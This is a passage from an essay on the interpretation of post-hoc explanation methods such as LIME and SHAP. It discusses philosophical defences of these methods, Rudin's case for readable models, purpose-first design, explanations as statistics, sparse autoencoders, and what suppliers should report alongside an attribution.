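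The same team used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three large machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The team found that 77 percent proposed a new method, 11 percent formally defined what an explanation should achieve, and 11 percent included a user study. The model's answers matched the researchers' in 88 percent of the 25 cases checked. The 12 percent error rate is as large as the two smaller figures, so those are rough, but it is too small to explain the lead of new methods.

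### Explanations as useful simplifications

Some philosophers argue that an explanation need not describe a model accurately. Hatherley and colleagues quote Andrés Páez, who points out that scientists learn from idealisations and simulations that are literally false. For example, a physicist may ignore friction and still predict a ball's path well enough. Hatherley and colleagues add that human experts often give reasons that don't match the mental process behind their judgment, and we rely on those reasons anyway. They also cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations helped people predict how changing the inputs would affect a model's output.

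Physicists can safely ignore friction because they know when it is small. Someone who treats a LIME coefficient as a useful simplification similarly needs to know where it stops being accurate. For a straight line fitted to a curved model, that means knowing how wide the neighbourhood is and how well the line fits. The defence is right that an explanation doesn't have to reproduce the model, but people who rely on the explanation still need to know what it leaves out.

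Oh offers a different defence based on reliabilism, the theory that a belief can be justified because a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't say how the process works. A nurse can learn a patient's temperature from a thermometer without knowing any physics. Oh applies this to scientists who use post-hoc methods to suggest hypotheses, provided they treat the explanations as approximations and test the results.

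This is a strong objection to requiring every user to understand the mechanics, but a weaker one to requiring that somebody does. Manufacturers calibrate thermometers against known temperatures, and Oh adopts the philosopher Juan Durán's version of reliabilism, which counts an algorithm's design and implementation among the signs of its reliability. Oh's defence also assumes openly accessible models in scientific research, so it doesn't cover a bank that controls both the model and the explanation.

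### Rudin's alternative

Cynthia Rudin would avoid the problem by not using black boxes for high-stakes decisions. In a 2019 article that Hatherley and colleagues quote, she argues that an explanation completely faithful to a model would equal the model, making the original unnecessary. Any other explanation must be wrong somewhere, so she thinks people should use a model they can read directly.

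Her argument works against explanations that are meant to stand in for the model, such as a small decision tree presented as a summary of a large forest, but not against every post-hoc explanation. A country's average height is a true fact about its population, although it leaves out almost everything else. Likewise, a SHAP value of −4 for time in the job can be exactly right without reproducing the bank's formula, and is wrong only if someone treats it as a fuller description of the model than it is.

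Rudin's practical advice doesn't depend on that argument. If a readable model is accurate enough, nobody has to trust a second algorithm or its supplier. Bordt and von Luxburg compared GAMs without interactions with random forests, boosted trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers on four tabular datasets. The GAMs did fairly well, although on the more complex datasets at least one model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate. A bank that scores applicants on a few dozen features may therefore lose little accuracy by following Rudin's advice.

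In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) argues that large language models have removed this choice in many settings, because nobody can replace one with a decision tree. He proposes letting a readable probabilistic model do the reasoning while a language model translates documents into that model's terms, but he describes the translation as an unsolved problem. Moshkovitz and colleagues (2026), Rudin among them, still prefer readable models where they are feasible, but accept that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available for models with no known readable form.

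A readable model also needs interpretation. Haufe and colleagues note that the suppressor problem arises in linear models and GAMs too. The blood pressure formula has only two features and anyone can check it by hand, yet a reader who sees the minus sign before age may still conclude that getting older protects against the disease. Rudin's advice ensures that the explanation matches the model, but it doesn't stop readers from drawing false conclusions about the world from that model.

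### Purpose before method

Haufe and colleagues would start neither with the mechanics nor with trials. They object that researchers usually design an algorithm first and look for uses afterwards, and they propose the reverse order:

1. find out what the users need to know;
2. turn that need into a formal problem;
3. design a method to solve it;
4. analyse the method mathematically;
5. test it on cases with known answers;
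6. improve other qualities, such as stability.

*Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) similarly complains that researchers present explanation methods as mathematical constructs without saying what the methods are for. On this view, the kind of analysis that Bordt and von Luxburg call a first step should be the fourth step.

The order makes sense for new methods, but people already use LIME and SHAP every day. For these, analysis can come first and show which question a method answers, as the theorem on additive models did for interventional SHAP. Moshkovitz and colleagues are more flexible about the order. They treat definitions, properties, evaluation and applications as interdependent, and let researchers start with any of them as long as they eventually connect it to the rest.

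Haufe and colleagues go too far when they require an association with the outcome for every common purpose. As the blood pressure example shows, an auditor may need to know about a feature that the model uses only as a correction. Their main point still holds, because the auditor and the doctor need methods that solve different formal problems.

### Why mathematics is not enough

Bordt and colleagues moved closer to this view in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, a year after the "first step" remark. They describe an explanation as a statistic of a function, but not every such statistic is an explanation, since a model's error rate and measures of its fairness are also statistics of a function. An explanation also needs an interpretation, which means that the statistic must capture an idea people already have and its link to that idea must be clear.

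They class much of the theoretical literature, including their own earlier work on LIME and SHAP, as the study of the mathematical properties of statistics. They consider this work useful, but it doesn't by itself connect a number to a question people ask.

Scientists can misread the p-value even though statisticians understand its mathematics thoroughly. It is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there is no real effect, but they often take it for the probability that there is no real effect. Suppose researchers test 1,000 treatments, of which 100 work, and count a p-value below 0.05 as a success. If their tests detect 80 percent of the treatments that work, they find 80 real effects. About 45 of the 900 useless treatments also get below 0.05 by chance. So about 45 of the 125 successes, or 36 percent, are false, whereas a careless reader might expect 5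 percent.

If people misread a statistic that has a clear interpretation, they are even more likely to misread one that has none. Bordt and colleagues think that most feature attributions have no clear interpretation. They describe two ways to argue that a formula captures an informal idea. One is convergence, as when several mathematicians in the 1930s defined computable functions in very different ways and their definitions turned out to be equivalent. The other is derivation, which means listing the properties that any good definition must have and proving that only one formula has them all.

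Attribution methods fail the first test because different methods identify different features as important. Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem looks like an argument of the second kind, but it doesn't specify which value function to use.

Because the methods don't converge, they can't all be measuring the same kind of importance, though each might still measure a kind of its own. For an additive score, interventional SHAP calculates how many points an applicant gained or lost because of a feature, compared with the average borrower. An applicant might want to know this, and it took mathematical analysis to establish that SHAP calculates it. Interpreting such a method therefore requires analysis, though someone still has to match the result to a question.

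Bordt and colleagues doubt that benchmarks can supply an interpretation. They find it absurd to collect some typical distributions and test whether the mean or the median interprets them better. But the comparison makes sense for a specific task. For example, multiplying a country's number of earners by their mean income gives the total income, while using the median can give a badly wrong total. Once the task is fixed, researchers can use a benchmark to choose between two explanations in the same way.

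Bordt and colleagues conclude that a question that already has its own statistic should be answered with that statistic. For example, an auditor checking whether a model is fair should use a fairness measure instead of looking for gender in a SHAP chart. They also expect most explanations, except counterfactuals, to be useful mainly to people trained in data science. Many researchers disagree and want to design explanations around the needs of ordinary users, hoping to support broad goals such as trust. Bordt and colleagues reply that no single statistic is likely to capture something so broad.

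### Research on the internals of neural networks

Bordt and colleagues briefly extend their argument to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer how a neural network works from the activity inside it. LIME and SHAP apply one fixed statistic to every model, whereas researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for a statistic that reveals something about a particular network. Bordt and colleagues would also ask which concrete questions that statistic can answer. They think researchers can answer this well in some cases, for example when training a simple classifier to read a meaningful fact from a network's activity.

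Sparse autoencoders illustrate the difficulty. These auxiliary networks break down a network's activity into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that users must choose how many can be active, just as LIME's users must choose a neighbourhood, and that nobody has formally stated how the choice affects what the components mean. They also cite studies from 2024 and 2025 in which sparse autoencoders were worse than simpler methods at steering a model's behaviour. Those studies don't test whether the components describe the network correctly, or whether a better account of their meaning would have made them more useful.

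### What to report with an explanation

If the meaning of an attribution depends on choices that its reader can't see, its supplier should at least state them. Sarpong and Commey propose ten items for studies to report. The right-hand column shows what a bank might write about a SHAP chart.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and output | the credit score, not the final decision |
| Features and their grouping | all debts added together |
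| Reference | 1,000 past borrowers |
| Value function | interventional |
| Sampling design | KernelSHAP with 2,000 sets of features |
| Mathematical properties | values add up to the score minus the average |
| Sampling error and random seed | values vary by about 0.1 points between runs |
| Sanity check | values change when the model is trained on shuffled labels |
| Faithfulness and stability | results of at least one test of each |
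| Known failures | effects can cancel and leave a value of zero |

Such a list would expose some of the tricks a supplier could use. A bank that explained its refusal of a woman's application by comparing her only with other women would have to say so. The list would also settle some apparent conflicts between methods, because a reader could see that two charts used different references. Sarpong and Commey therefore regard dependence on the reference as a fault only when a researcher hides the choice or presents the result as the only correct one.

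Sarpong and Commey's ten items don't cover who will use the numbers or what for, but the shorter checklist from Moshkovitz and colleagues does. It covers whether a paper defines its goal precisely, makes claims that an experiment could refute, tests faithfulness in a way that fits the goal, names a real use, and evaluates the explanation with the intended users. A bank could complete all ten of Sarpong and Commey's items truthfully and still send a loan applicant a chart that doesn't show whether a higher income would have got her the loan.
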